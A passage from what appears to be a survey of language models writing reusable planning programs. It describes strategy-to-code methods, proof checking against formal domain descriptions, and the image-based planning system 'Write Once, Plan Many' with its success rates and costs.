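A language model can also write a general policy, a program that produces a plan for any task in a domain without searching. Because no search checks the steps, an error in the program can make its plans invalid. Katz and colleagues describe an early method in which the model explained a strategy in English and then turned it into code. In some domains the strategy itself was wrong, so the program would fail even if it implemented the strategy correctly. In a later method, the model writes the strategy as pseudo-code and works through example tasks by hand to find mistakes before writing the program.

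The machine-checked proofs by Stein and colleagues rule out such mistakes relative to the formal domain description that the researchers gave the model. If that description lacked a precondition, the proof would still pass the check, but the plans would fail when carried out.

*Write Once, Plan Many* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applies the construction-time approach to planning from images, where a program that misreads an object's position can return a plan that is valid for the recorded state but impossible in the real scene. The system receives the rules in English and one practice scene without a solution. GPT-5.6 Luna then writes separate programs to read the scene, draw the recorded state as an image, simulate actions, and make plans. Comparing the drawing with the original scene reveals reading errors, and simulating the plans reveals errors in the planner.

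Across 15 types of task, including mazes, Rubik's cubes and packing boxes, the finished programs solved 99.3% of new tasks. Programs that the stronger GPT-6 Astra wrote in a single attempt solved 80.9%. When Astra wrote new code for every task, it solved 90.7%, at a cost of about 17 cents per task. Building a reusable system cost about 40 cents per type of task, so it was cheaper from the third task of each type onwards.

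The researchers built each system five times from scratch. Each finished program is fixed, but the programs can differ from one build to the next. Success was measured with validators that the language model had not written. A new domain may have no such validator, and if the model gets a rule wrong, its simulator can accept the same impossible actions that its planner produces.
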